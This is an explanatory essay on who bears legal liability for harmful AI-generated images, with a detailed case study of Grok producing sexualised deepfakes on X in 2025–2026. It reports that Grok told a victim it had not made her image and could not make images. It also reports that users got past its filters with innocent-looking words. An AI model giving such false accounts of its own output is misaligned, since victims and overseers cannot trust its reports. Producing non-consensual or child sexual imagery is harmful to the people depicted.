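# Who Should Be Liable for Harmful AI-Generated Content: Developers, Deployers, Prompters, Distributors or Viewers

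## Who handles generated content, and how law assigns liability

Generative AI systems make text, images, audio and video on request, and some of it harms people. Men use them to turn photos of women they know into fake nudes. Other users get sexual images of children, near copies of a song, or advice that puts someone in hospital. The law of liability for AI-generated content determines who is legally responsible for such harm in criminal cases, private lawsuits and regulatory proceedings.

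Liability for harmful AI-generated content is contested mostly because so many parties handle the content. One company trains the model, another may run it as a website, a user types the request, a social network distributes the result, and thousands of people view it. Legislatures and courts have to decide which one or more of them to hold liable. Lawyers and economists spent decades studying the same problem in car accidents, corporate fraud that involved outside accountants, and defamation on message boards, and much of their work also applies to image generators.

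### One image and the people behind it

In a hypothetical case, a woman posts a holiday photo. A male coworker uploads it to a website that turns it into a fake nude, and he shares the result in a group chat.

Well before the man found the website, a developer, meaning whoever trains a model and decides how to release it, trained an image model on a huge collection of pictures from the web, including nudity, and published its parameters. That made it an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. An adapter trained the model further on pornography until it drew naked bodies well. A deployer built the website around the adapted model, with an upload button and a price list. Software like this, which turns a real person's photo into a fake sexual image, is called a nudification tool. The man is the prompter. The chat platform is a distributor, and so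 is anyone who forwards the picture. The firm that processes his card payment, the company that rents servers to the site and the search engine that led him there are supporting services. Anyone who opens or saves the picture is a viewer. The woman, who did nothing beyond having a presence online, is now the subject of a non-consensual intimate image, which is a real or fabricated sexual image of an identifiable person that someone made or shared without that person's consent.

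The prompter knows who the woman in the photo is and that she never agreed to the image. He can prevent the harm by not requesting the image, but he probably can't afford to compensate her. The deployer sees both the photo and the request before the image exists, so it can refuse, keep records or close his account, but it can't tell whether she consented. Deployers range from giant technology companies to shell companies with a rented server, so their ability to pay varies widely.

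Those further up the supply chain know less about what will be generated. The adapter knows what the modified model is good at but not who will appear in the pictures, and may be a pseudonymous hobbyist with no money. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that the people who build a base model may know nothing about how or why others will later modify it. A developer can still remove nudity from the training data, train the model to resist requests for it, or keep the parameters private, but it can do nothing about copies people have already downloaded. Developers often have money, though a university group that releases a model may not.

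A distributor gets the picture only after it is made. It can delete the picture and block new uploads of the same file, and the large platforms can pay damages. Supporting services rarely see any single image. A payment firm knows its merchant, but its only strong measure is to stop serving the whole site. Viewers may not know that the picture is fake or that the woman it shows objected. Each can decline to keep it, but few could pay much in damages.

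So the parties with more money tend to have less knowledge, which is a large part of why liability is hard to place. The chain is also a simplification. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used over 13,000 public documents to identify a network of about 9,700 organisations, many of them in several roles at once. For example, one company develops, deploys and distributes Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Cen and colleagues warn that responsibility fragments when many organisations jointly produce a system.

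### The forms liability takes

A criminal offence lets the state prosecute, and the threat of prison can deter people who have no money to pay damages. Private damages go to the victim, who first has to find the defendant and pay for the lawsuit. A regulatory fine goes to the state, and an agency can often impose one for a missing safeguard before anyone is injured. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and safety rules: whether officials or private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay in full, whether the injurer might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. These considerations favour lawsuits when companies understand the danger better than officials do, and safety rules when the people responsible can't pay or can't be found.

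The main division in private law is between negligence, where a party pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, and strict liability, where it pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts mostly use negligence and reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that requiring the activity to be uncommon is a mistake. His objection matters for AI because image generation is very common.

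The man in the example is directly liable if his own act breaks the law. Secondary liability applies to someone who helped, encouraged or profited from another person's wrong, and it usually depends on what the helper knew. When several parties are liable for one injury, joint and several liability lets the victim collect the whole sum from any of them. If she wins $100,000 against the prompter, the website and its host, she can collect all of it from the host, which may then seek the other two's shares from them. If they have no money, the host bears the whole loss. Plaintiffs therefore tend to sue the defendant with the most money, who may have had the least to do with the harm. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, an article on securities law, compares professionals who each monitor part of one client's business to such joint wrongdoers, and finds gaps in enforcement where monitoring is divided.

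A safe harbour protects a party from liability if it meets set conditions. The standard example is the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) describes the Act as letting an intermediary escape liability for infringing material it hosts if it sets up thorough ways to investigate and act on such material. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is less demanding and shields online services from liability for content that somebody else provided.

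The origin of section 230 shows how badly placed liability can discourage moderation. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, describes two defamation cases that preceded it. In 1991 a court treated the online service CompuServe like a bookseller, a passive conduit, and did not hold it liable. In 1995 another court treated its competitor Prodigy like a newspaper, because Prodigy screened messages to keep the service family-friendly. The screening had worsened Prodigy's legal position, and the court acknowledged that Prodigy might now prefer to be more passive. Congress passed section 230 the next year. Whether it covers a chatbot or image generator is unsettled. The statute dealt with hosting other people's content, as *Operational Agency* (2026) observes, and a generator makes something that no user uploaded.

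### The economics of choosing a party

The most influential answer to who should pay for an accident comes from the law professor Guido Calabresi. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) set the goal of minimizing the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. The cost of an accident should therefore fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, whom Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) called the cheapest cost avoider in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*. When it is uncertain who that is, as it often is, Calabresi and Melamed would charge the party that can most easily get the cheapest avoider to act, for example by changing a price or a contract.

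The user who uploads a fake nude seems to be the one who could prevent the harm most cheaply. Spier and Van Loo (2025) point out in *Foundations for Platform Liability* that not uploading a sexual deepfake costs a malicious user nothing, while a platform has to buy software or pay staff to find it. Ideally, the law would hold only the user liable, but he may be anonymous or abroad, and he may have no savings.

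Calabresi and Melamed considered the distribution of wealth and justice as well as efficiency. They distinguished rights by how the law protects them. A liability rule lets anyone override a right by paying a price that an official body sets. A property rule requires the holder's agreement first. An inalienability rule forbids the transfer even when both sides want it. If damages were the only sanction, a rich man could make a fake nude of his colleague and pay the set price. Few people think she should have to give up her right for money. This is a reason for criminal penalties whether or not prompters can pay damages, and it is stronger still for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), where no agreement could be valid.

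The economist Steven Shavell formally analysed injurers who are judgment-proof, meaning they cannot pay in full for the harm they cause, in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A person with $30,000 regards a $100,000 judgment the same way as a $30,000 one, since he loses everything either way. Let *x* be the cost of taking care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident, which falls as care rises, and *L* the loss. The socially best *x* minimises *x + p(x)L*. Under strict liability, an injurer who has assets *y* below *L* and considers only his average cost minimises *x + p(x)y* instead. He therefore takes too little care, and if *y* is small enough he takes none.

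A negligence rule lessens this problem, because taking reasonable care removes liability entirely instead of just making it less likely. Some injurers who couldn't cover the loss will therefore still find it worth being careful. Shavell also discussed remedies: compulsory insurance, minimum assets, safety regulation, criminal sanctions, and extending liability to someone connected with the injurer. Extending liability works only to the extent that the other party has money at stake and some control over what the injurer does. A payment firm has plenty of money at stake, but its control is blunt.

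In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) worked out when to rely on such third parties. He defined gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it, and he had lawyers and accountants in mind. Zittrain sets out Kraakman's four tests. First, the misconduct must be serious, and practicable penalties must be unable to deter it. Second, the gatekeeper must lack enough incentive to intervene without liability. Third, the gatekeeper must be able to stop the misconduct reliably, even if the wrongdoer has other options. Fourth, legal rules must be able to get the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost, and Kraakman included the cost to innocent customers.

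A nudification site's suppliers pass the first test easily. On the second, Spier and Van Loo argue that platforms earn money from bad actors, who view advertisements and generate engagement like other users, and that the market gives platforms little reason to protect what they call involuntary bystanders, people hurt whether or not they use the service. The third test is harder to meet, because a man turned away by one website can try another, or run a downloaded model at home without any gatekeeper. Zittrain expected that once central file-sharing services disappeared, pressure would move to the software's developers. Developers of open-weight models are in much the same position.

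Kraakman's roles require different levels of effort. A whistleblower reports what it happens to find, a bouncer turns away people who fail a simple check, and a chaperone watches a client closely over time. A payment firm that drops a merchant acts as a bouncer. A deployer that checks each request is closer to a chaperone, and strict liability for every harmful request it misses could lead it to refuse many innocent ones.

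Liability rules also affect how much of a risky activity people do. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) gives the example of taxi drivers who drive carefully but still hit some pedestrians. Under negligence, the drivers owe nothing for those accidents, so fares leave out the cost and people take too many taxis. Under strict liability, fares rise by the expected cost of the accidents and demand falls. Shavell also showed that no rule of this type gets both sides' activity right when victims can also reduce the risk. For fake nudes, the victim's "activity" is having photos of herself online, and there is little reason to want her to do less of it.

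### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An image service produces 10,000 abusive images a year, each doing $5,000 of harm, for a total of $50m. Police or lawyers catch one prompter in 200, and he can pay $10,000. The expected penalty is therefore $50 an image, or one per cent of the harm.

To make the expected penalty match the harm, a court would have to take $1m from each prompter it caught. Liability fails here because some injurers escape and others can't pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, object that earlier writers treated these two problems as one. Fixing either would be enough here. If every prompter were caught, each one's $10,000 would cover a $5,000 judgment. If prompters were millionaires, catching one in 200 would be enough. Neither is likely, so we should consider what other parties could do.

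The deployer could run a filter that costs $2m a year and stops 90 per cent of the images. The developer could retrain the model for $10m a year, which would halve the remaining harm. Unlike the filter, retraining also works on downloaded copies, assuming that people download the retrained version. *D* is the yearly harm from those copies.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Harm left on the service | Harm left from downloads | Total cost to society |
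|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $50m | *D* | $50m + *D* |
| Filter | $2m | $5m | *D* | $7m + *D* |
| Retraining | $10m | $25m | *D*/2 | $35m + *D*/2 |
| Both | $12m | $2.5m | *D*/2 | $14.5m + *D*/2 |

The filter prevents far more harm than it costs, whatever else happens. Without the filter, retraining would also be worthwhile, preventing $25m of harm for $10m. With the filter running, only $5m of harm remains on the service, and retraining prevents half of it. To cover its cost, retraining must prevent another $7.5m of harm from downloaded copies. Since it halves that harm too, *D* must be at least $15m, which is equivalent to 3,000 images a year made on private machines.

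Now suppose one company is both developer and deployer, and the law holds it liable only for images made on its own service. Retraining would cost it $10m and save it only $2.5m in liability, so it will add the filter but won't retrain, even if downloaded copies of the model do $100m of harm. To give it a reason to retrain, the law would have to hold developers liable for what other people do with their models.

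Many people object to that. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against it for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. It argues that American law has long protected the makers of foundational technologies from suits over misuse, and that a fault standard would become strict liability in practice because almost any misuse of a general-purpose model is foreseeable in some sense. Wang and colleagues reach a related position for a different reason. They want rules aimed at particular uses and at everyone who contributes to the risk, because rules for the model itself can only target technical features such as its size. The arithmetic doesn't refute either view, but it suggests that the dispute is partly about how large the harm *D* is and how well retraining survives an adapter who wants to undo it, and courts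 will rarely have good figures for either.

Strict liability and negligence differ in who bears the $5m of harm that the filter doesn't prevent. If *D* is below $15m, a court that weighs costs against benefits would treat the filter as reasonable care and require nothing more. Under negligence, a service that uses the filter then owes nothing, and the women in the remaining 1,000 images bear the loss. Under strict liability, the service pays the $5m, which adds five cents to the cost of each image if it makes 100 million images of all kinds a year.

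Whether five cents matters depends on the business. Suppose the image feature earns $4m a year before these costs. Under negligence, the company buys the filter, keeps $2m and continues to run the feature, although it causes more harm than it earns. Under strict liability, the company faces $7m of costs and closes the feature. That is the right result if the feature is worth only $4m in total. If users get far more value from it than they pay for, strict liability has closed a feature worth keeping. This is the reasonable version of the complaint that liability discourages innovation.

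The comparison changes if the service is a small operator with $3m in assets and no other income. Under strict liability it loses the $3m with or without the filter, because even the filtered harm exceeds its assets. Under negligence, spending $2m on the filter clears it of liability and leaves it with $1m. This illustrates Shavell's point about sharper incentives, but the point doesn't always hold. MacMinn (2002) found in *On the Judgment Proof Problem* that strict liability can lead to more care than negligence when precautions require money rather than effort. With only $1m in assets, the service won't buy a $2m filter under either rule.

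Compulsory insurance might help with such firms. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that requiring insurance tends to improve incentives when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and weakens them when they can't. An insurer could test a filter fairly easily. A site that exists to make fake nudes would presumably not buy insurance, so stopping it would fall to prosecutors and the firms it depends on.

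### Where real cases differ

The example holds fixed several things that vary a lot in practice, including whether the output is illegal in itself. A sexual image of a real child is unlawful whoever holds it and whatever they say about consent, so a host that recognises one can act without knowing more. A fake nude of an adult may be a crime or a private joke between spouses, and the host can't tell which from the image alone. Whether a copied song is legal may depend on a licence or an exception in copyright law. Dangerous advice is often legal. The more the answer depends on facts outside the output, the more often a filter or platform will block lawful content or allow unlawful content.

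Enforcement also depends on whether there is an identifiable victim. The woman in the holiday photo can sue, or at least send a complaint that identifies the picture. A record company knows its catalogue and employs lawyers to defend it. But an entirely synthetic image of a child may depict no real person, so no one can claim damages and enforcement falls to prosecutors and regulators.

Who can prevent a harm also depends on when it occurs. Someone who learns that a colleague has made a fake nude of her may feel violated even if he never shows it to anyone, and requiring platforms to remove pictures does not prevent that. Much of the damage to her reputation comes later, when the image is distributed and a platform can still limit the damage. Instructions for an attack cause harm only when somebody follows them, perhaps months later and without involving any platform or payment firm. In that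 case, only the prompter and whoever trained or ran the model ever had a chance to step in.

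## Grok on X: one company as developer, deployer and distributor

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X found that they could reply to a woman's photo and ask Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to show her in a bikini. Grok would post a realistic picture in the same public thread. In the holiday-photo example, the developer, the nudification website and the chat platform were unconnected. Here one corporate group developed the model, ran it and distributed the pictures, so liability for any of those three roles would have fallen on the same owner. For much of 2026, the group has argued that the prompter is mainly responsible.

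xAI and X Corp. are legally separate companies, but SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, became the parent of both in February 2026. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's privacy investigation report, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), xAI develops Grok and runs both its standalone app and the @Grok account on X. X Corp. runs the network and a Grok chat window inside it. xAI has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence. Pictures that someone requests from @Grok in a public thread are public by default, while those from the app or the chat window stay private unless the user shares a link or posts them.

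### From the edit button to the location blocks

Grok could alter photos long before the scandal. xAI began letting people ask the @Grok account for images in March 2025 and for edits about a month later. That summer it released Grok Imagine, a better model with a "spicy" mode that produced nudity. Fifteen groups called for an investigation in August. The Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026) notes that the tool was then part of a separate app, which made it somewhat harder to use real photos.

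Much of that friction disappeared on 23 and 24 December, when an "Edit Image" button appeared on pictures across X, including other people's, and image generation opened to users who didn't pay. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it began investigating on 28 December. The same day, the @Grok account posted an apology for a sexualised picture of two girls with estimated ages of 12 to 16. Editing stayed open to everyone for another eleven days.

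Most of the pressure in those days came from politicians and regulators. On 5 January the consumer federation renewed its call for enforcement, and Ofcom (2026), the UK communications regulator, contacted X. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, called the trend disgraceful, and US Senator Ted Cruz called for guardrails. On 8 January xAI limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers. According to the *Class Action Complaint* (2026) that the law firm Berger Montague filed for a woman identified as Jane Doe, non-subscribers then got replies saying that the feature required a subscription, with a link to buy one.

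Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so the next day. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the paywall as a response to those bans, but the paywall came first. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Two days later, X announced that the @Grok account would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothes, and that the company would block such images where they are illegal.

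No court had ruled by then, and Doe's lawyers didn't file until 23 January. The timing suggests that X was responding more to the prospect of large fines or of losing access to whole countries than to private lawsuits. Growing bad publicity could also explain some of the response.

### How many images, and of whom

The non-profit AI Forensics analysed more than 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January. More than half showed people in minimal attire, and about 400, or 2 per cent, showed someone who looked 18 or younger. The second figure includes people who look exactly 18 and, as the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reports it, concerns apparent age and not what the person was wearing or doing, so it isn't a count of abuse images.

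Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, reports that researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million Grok images and scaled up the results. They estimated that users had created and posted about 3 million sexualised images on X between 29 December and 8 January, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children.

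The estimate of 3 million sexualised images is more reliable than the estimate for children. The first implies that roughly 13,000 of the sampled images were sexualised, so sampling error hardly matters. The second implies only about 100 sampled images, so chance alone could move it by around a fifth in either direction. Each of those 100 also depended on a person's or a program's judgement of age. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to at least 23,000 CSAM images, which turns an estimate based on appearance into a minimum count of illegal files.

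A *New York Times* review that Berger Montague cite gave a lower estimate. It found that at least 1.8 million of 4.4 million images, or 41 per cent, most likely contained sexualised imagery of women. The review covered nine days instead of eleven and left out men and children, so some gap between the two totals is to be expected.

We can't assume that each of the 3 million images was a legal wrong. Some of the people in the pictures may have consented, and others may not have been real. Many bikini pictures may also fall outside legal definitions of an intimate image. The Office of the Attorney General of Virginia's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* lists "other non-consensual sexualized images" separately from intimate imagery and CSAM.

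The companies' own figures are much more limited. X Corp. told the Canadian commissioner that it had removed 126 posts after reports from Canadian users. xAI said it could not reliably produce a similar breakdown for standalone Grok. The companies' reports of suspected child exploitation to the American clearing house for such material rose from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. Oregon, which is suing the companies, treats the increase as evidence of poor safeguards, but the number of reports would also rise if the companies searched more thoroughly.

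### Did the restrictions work?

By 13 and 14 January, people in minimal attire appeared in close to 10 per cent of the images AI Forensics sampled, down from more than half. Almost all of this fall came before the location blocks, so the paywall probably caused some of it, along with any filter changes xAI made that week. Berger Montague argue that requests "did not slow down" after the paywall and cite an estimate of 1,500 sexualised deepfakes an hour on 9 January. But news reports had put the earlier rate above 6,000 an hour. If the two estimates are comparable, the paywall cut production by about three quarters but still left a rate of 36,000 a day.

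A paywall could make prompters easier to trace and catch, because subscribers leave payment details. The low chance of catching them was one of the two weaknesses in the worked example. But the company also earns money from the prompters who remain, and Virginia argues in its lawsuit that the paywall "simply made that generation profitable".

Later checks found gaps in the restrictions, but none gives a rate to compare with January's. Virginia alleges that people could still make the images through the standalone app and website after the January announcement. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, and that guides to getting around the restrictions circulated openly. The pictures may be old, so they are better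 evidence of poor removal than of Grok still fulfilling new requests. The guides are better evidence that people still thought they could get around the restrictions.

The same month, the Canadian commissioner concluded that the companies now had several layers of safeguards but hadn't shown that these worked. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Virginia's investigators ran their own tests in the autumn and got inconsistent results.

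### X's case against the prompters

The companies told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that "users bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate". X Corp. argued that a user who instructs @Grok initiates and determines any use of personal information. The companies said that "adversarial users" got past the safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". A November 2026 statement said that these users had deliberately broken the terms of service, that software now screens every prompt and output, and that those responsible should be prosecuted. xAI has also sued a user.

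There is a reasonable economic argument for holding the prompter liable, since the prompter can usually prevent the harm at the lowest cost. But the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate amounts to 190 images a minute, which is too many for any police force to investigate.

The evidence also only partly supports the claim that users evaded Grok's safeguards. The plaintiffs in the Doe case say that users typed plain instructions such as "Remove her clothes". According to Virginia, xAI's published instructions told the model to "assume good intent" and stated that "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily imply someone underage. Failing to filter the word "floss" on the first day is an ordinary mistake. If the filter still misses the word a week later, with the results in public view, the company has had a chance to fix it, which no prompter had.

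The commissioner rejected the companies' position because, although users supply the photos and prompts, the companies collect and process them as a business, using a tool that they built and host. Canadian privacy law therefore required valid consent from the people in the pictures, and the companies admitted that they had no process for getting it. This reasoning doesn't excuse the prompter, because the law can hold both him and the deployer liable. It often does when one person misuses something that another supplied carelessly, so the prompter's guilt isn't a reason to spare the deployer, contrary to X's defence.

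### Unsafe design and broken promises

The American plaintiffs rely on two different ideas of what the companies did wrong. The Doe complaint shows the first. On 2 January a woman in South Carolina posted a fully clothed photo of herself on X. The next morning she found a Grok-generated picture of herself in a revealing bikini, posted publicly with nothing to mark it as fake. She reported it several times a day, and X removed it on the third day, after more than 100 people had seen it. When she complained through Grok, the chatbot generated replies saying that it had not made the image and could not make images. She missed about five hours of work without pay.

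Her main claim is that Grok has a defective design. Under this theory, a court asks whether the product's risks outweighed its benefits and whether a feasible alternative would have reduced the harm, regardless of what xAI promised anybody. Berger Montague list several alternatives: removing sexual material from the training data, hiring outsiders to attack the system before release, filtering prompts, and checking each image before anyone sees it. They say OpenAI and Google take such steps. They also propose changes specific to X, such as stopping Grok from posting edited pictures publicly and letting it delete its own posts when the person depicted objects.

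The complaint also claims negligence, based on the same omissions. The design claim is in a sense less strict than the term "strict liability" suggests, since weighing a design against its alternatives looks a lot like asking whether the company was careful. Like the filter in the worked example, the safeguards would have to be worth their cost. That is probably the easier part of the case, since rivals already use them. Proving that a particular safeguard would have stopped a particular picture may be harder.

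Other victims have made different legal claims. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued after Grok produced pictures of her in a bikini. According to Feiner's *Grok undressed the mother of one of Elon Musk's kids*, she calls the tool a public nuisance, the legal term for unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares. Three young women and girls from Tennessee filed a separate class action in March over CSAM. Their complaint, Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), alleges that xAI also licensed its model to other companies, often abroad, whose apps customers used to make such material. On that theory, xAI is liable as a developer even when another company is the deployer. Michigan Public (2026) reported in July that the litigation had expanded to include a Wyoming woman whose stepfather allegedly used Grok to make thousands of explicit images.

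Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November 2026, mainly alleging that the companies misled consumers about their safeguards. Both states cite, for example, X's policy of "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation. Baltimore had brought a case under its own consumer protection ordinance in March. These claims rest on the difference between what the companies promised and what the product did, so a state doesn't have to find the woman in the picture or show which filter would have protected her. Any penalties go to the state.

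That makes the claims easier to bring, but a company can close the gap between its promises and its product by promising less instead of improving the product. Prodigy's screening of messages created a similar incentive problem. The states quote xAI's advertising of "spicy" content as proof that weak safeguards were a deliberate choice, but X could reply that nobody who saw the advertising expected strict ones. That reply is weaker in the case of someone who only posted holiday photos on X and never looked at Grok's marketing.

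Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was in itself an unconscionable trade practice. This claim avoids some of the difficulties above and is close to a design claim, but without a personal injury.

The size of any penalty will depend on how the courts count violations. According to Popular AI, the maximum for each wilful violation is $2,500 in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon, and Oregon wants each misrepresentation, omission or unconscionable tactic to count separately. If a court found ten misleading statements and no other violations, Oregon could collect at most $250,000 in penalties. That would be trivial for a group that, according to Clubic, put its Grok-related legal risks above €460 million in a stock-market filing. Both states also want an injunction that forces changes to the product, which could matter far more.

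### Section 230 and a model's own output

The companies will probably invoke section 230 before any of the private claims reaches a jury. For the defence to apply, the defendant must provide or use an interactive computer service, which X plainly does. The claim must also treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of information, and that information must come from "another information content provider", meaning somebody else who created it.

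Most of the dispute over AI concerns the last part. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a picture can have more than one creator. In 2008 the federal appeals court that covers California applied this definition to Roommates.com, a site for finding flatmates. The site required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to match people. The court held that the site had helped to develop that content and so lost its protection for it. The site kept its protection for what users wrote in an open text box. The test was whether the site had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful.

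Suppose a man makes a fake nude on his own computer and uploads it to X. Because X only hosts the image he created, section 230 blocks most private suits against X. If he instead types a short request under a woman's photo and the @Grok account posts the result, xAI could argue that he supplied the unlawful idea, that another user supplied the face, and that Grok is a neutral tool that carries out all sorts of requests, like photo-editing software. Lieff Cabraser answer that the user controls nothing after the prompt and that the image is "the model's own creation".

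The plaintiffs seem to have the better argument under the Roommates.com test, because the realistic body makes the picture harmful and neither the man nor the woman provided it. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar suggestion in 2023, during oral argument at the Supreme Court in *Gonzalez v. Google*. He suggested that a program that writes its own text goes beyond choosing or arranging what others wrote, and so might not have protection, but the Court decided the case without reaching section 230. The case for treating the user as the only creator is much stronger if the user describes every detail of a defamatory story and the model only corrects the grammar.

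The division between the two companies could matter here as well. If xAI created the picture, X Corp. can argue that it merely hosted content from "another" provider, its sister company. A court might not accept this argument, given how closely X had built Grok into the network. The first Doe complaint named only xAI and so avoided the problem.

Plaintiffs can also try to avoid Section 230 by suing over a company's own design. In 2021 the same appeals court let parents sue Snapchat over a filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged their sons to drive too fast, because the claim did not depend on anyone's message. The Doe design claim takes the same approach, although xAI can reply that the injury in this case did come from a particular image. Claims about false safety promises are even less likely to be barred, because a company's promises are its own speech. Section 230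 also does not affect federal criminal law and has an exception for some civil sex-trafficking claims, which may be why the Tennessee complaint includes one.

The early disputes in the Doe case have been about procedure. Since November 2024, X's terms have required users to sue it in the northern district of Texas, which doesn't include the company's headquarters. xAI asked Judge P. Casey Pitts in San José to transfer the case there and to pause it during related criminal proceedings. According to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*, three of the four plaintiffs had X accounts, and xAI says that each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice of new terms. xAI adds that three judges in the same Californian district have enforced the clause. The plaintiffs' lawyers reply that xAI has no screenshot of the sign-up screens, and that one plaintiff joined in 2009 under terms that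 didn't bind him to later changes.

The law professor Eric Goldman told KQED that X was "judge shopping". Judge Pitts has let the plaintiffs keep their pseudonyms, but he had not decided whether the case would move to Texas when KQED reported on it. Terms of service are a contract with users, but a clause in them can also affect people in the pictures, who may never have agreed to it. The fourth plaintiff's father allegedly used Grok to alter pictures of her as a child, and nobody claims that she ever used X.

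### British and European duties on platforms

Regulators in the UK and the EU are investigating X under laws that require platforms to manage the risk of illegal content, so they treat it mainly as a distributor. They don't need to decide who created an image.

The UK's Online Safety Act covers services where users encounter each other's content, search services, and services that publish pornography. X is in the first group. It must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to keep people from encountering it, and remove it quickly. If X fails to do so, it can face a fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, a court can order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw, or internet providers to block the site.

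This scheme doesn't cover standalone Grok well. Ofcom explained in February that the Act doesn't cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search the web, and it can't generate pornography. Ofcom considered investigating xAI over age checks for pornographic material, but these checks protect children who might see the pictures, not the women in them. Ofcom said it was "currently unable to investigate" the making of illegal images in the standalone service.

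The product's design made this line especially awkward. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the "Edit Image" button on X sent people to standalone Grok, where they made the picture and could then post it on X. So a user started on a regulated service, made the image on a largely unregulated one, and returned to the regulated service to publish it. From 6 February it was a crime in the UK to create a non-consensual intimate image of an adult or to ask for one. The prompter could therefore be prosecuted for requesting an image, while Ofcom couldn't hold the deployer responsible for producing it.

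The Crime and Policing Act 2026 addresses the gap: it provides for extending the Online Safety Act's illegal-content duties to AI chatbots. This moves part of the burden from the distributor to the deployer. The new duties won't decide the existing case, which concerns what X did under the old ones.

Ofcom has narrowed that case and is now concentrating on illegal content. On 14 October it dropped its assessment of several child-protection duties, without making findings, after X fixed a flaw in its age checks for pornography. At the start of December the case was still open, and Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) recorded no provisional finding against X.

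The European Commission opened its inquiry on 26 January under the Digital Services Act. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) identifies Articles 34 and 35 as the main provisions, which require X to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service. The inquiry also covers whether X produced a special risk report before it deployed Grok's features (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission could find a breach of the duty to produce this report without knowing how many of the 3 million images were illegal.

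But it would have to treat Grok as part of X's service or as a related system. Vergnolle argues that all three versions of Grok are one or the other, yet none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One report classified the spread of CSAM on X as a "low risk item". Vergnolle thinks the Commission should stop platforms from leaving built-in services out of their assessments, and she doubts that Europe needs its new ban on nudification tools as much as it needs enforcement of the older law. The Commission had not reached a decision when she wrote on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after the inquiry began.

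Canada's privacy commissioner finished his investigation in five months and found that both companies had broken the law. Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* reports that he recommended they suspend the tool until they had protections in place. He could not fine the companies or order them to comply, and his office used the case to ask for both powers.

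## Minnesota's ban on offering nudification tools

In May 2026, Minnesota passed the first American law against offering nudification tools. It gave the state's attorney general the power to fine, which Canada's commissioner had to ask for. Since 1 August, a company that lets people make fake nudes can be fined up to $500,000 for each one made. The law places liability mainly on the deployer. Because it had a fixed start date and xAI told a court what it changed in response, we can make a rough before-and-after comparison.

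The law grew out of a case much like that of the holiday photo. Three women told a state House committee in February that a man they knew and trusted had made sexual images of them. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes their testimony. Jessica Guistolise said he took a family photo from her private Facebook account and made images of more than 80 other women. Megan Hurley missed two months of work and went into debt while helping to identify and notify the others. Only one of the 198 legislators who voted on the bill opposed it.

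### What the statute forbids

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* applies to anyone who "owns or controls" a website, app, program or other service. That person must not let users access, download or use the service to nudify an image, and must not nudify one on a user's behalf. Nobody may advertise or promote such a service. The law seems to cover developers that offer a model for download as well as companies that run one online, though it's less clear what it would require for copies people have already downloaded. It doesn't cover users who request the images, but other state and federal laws do.

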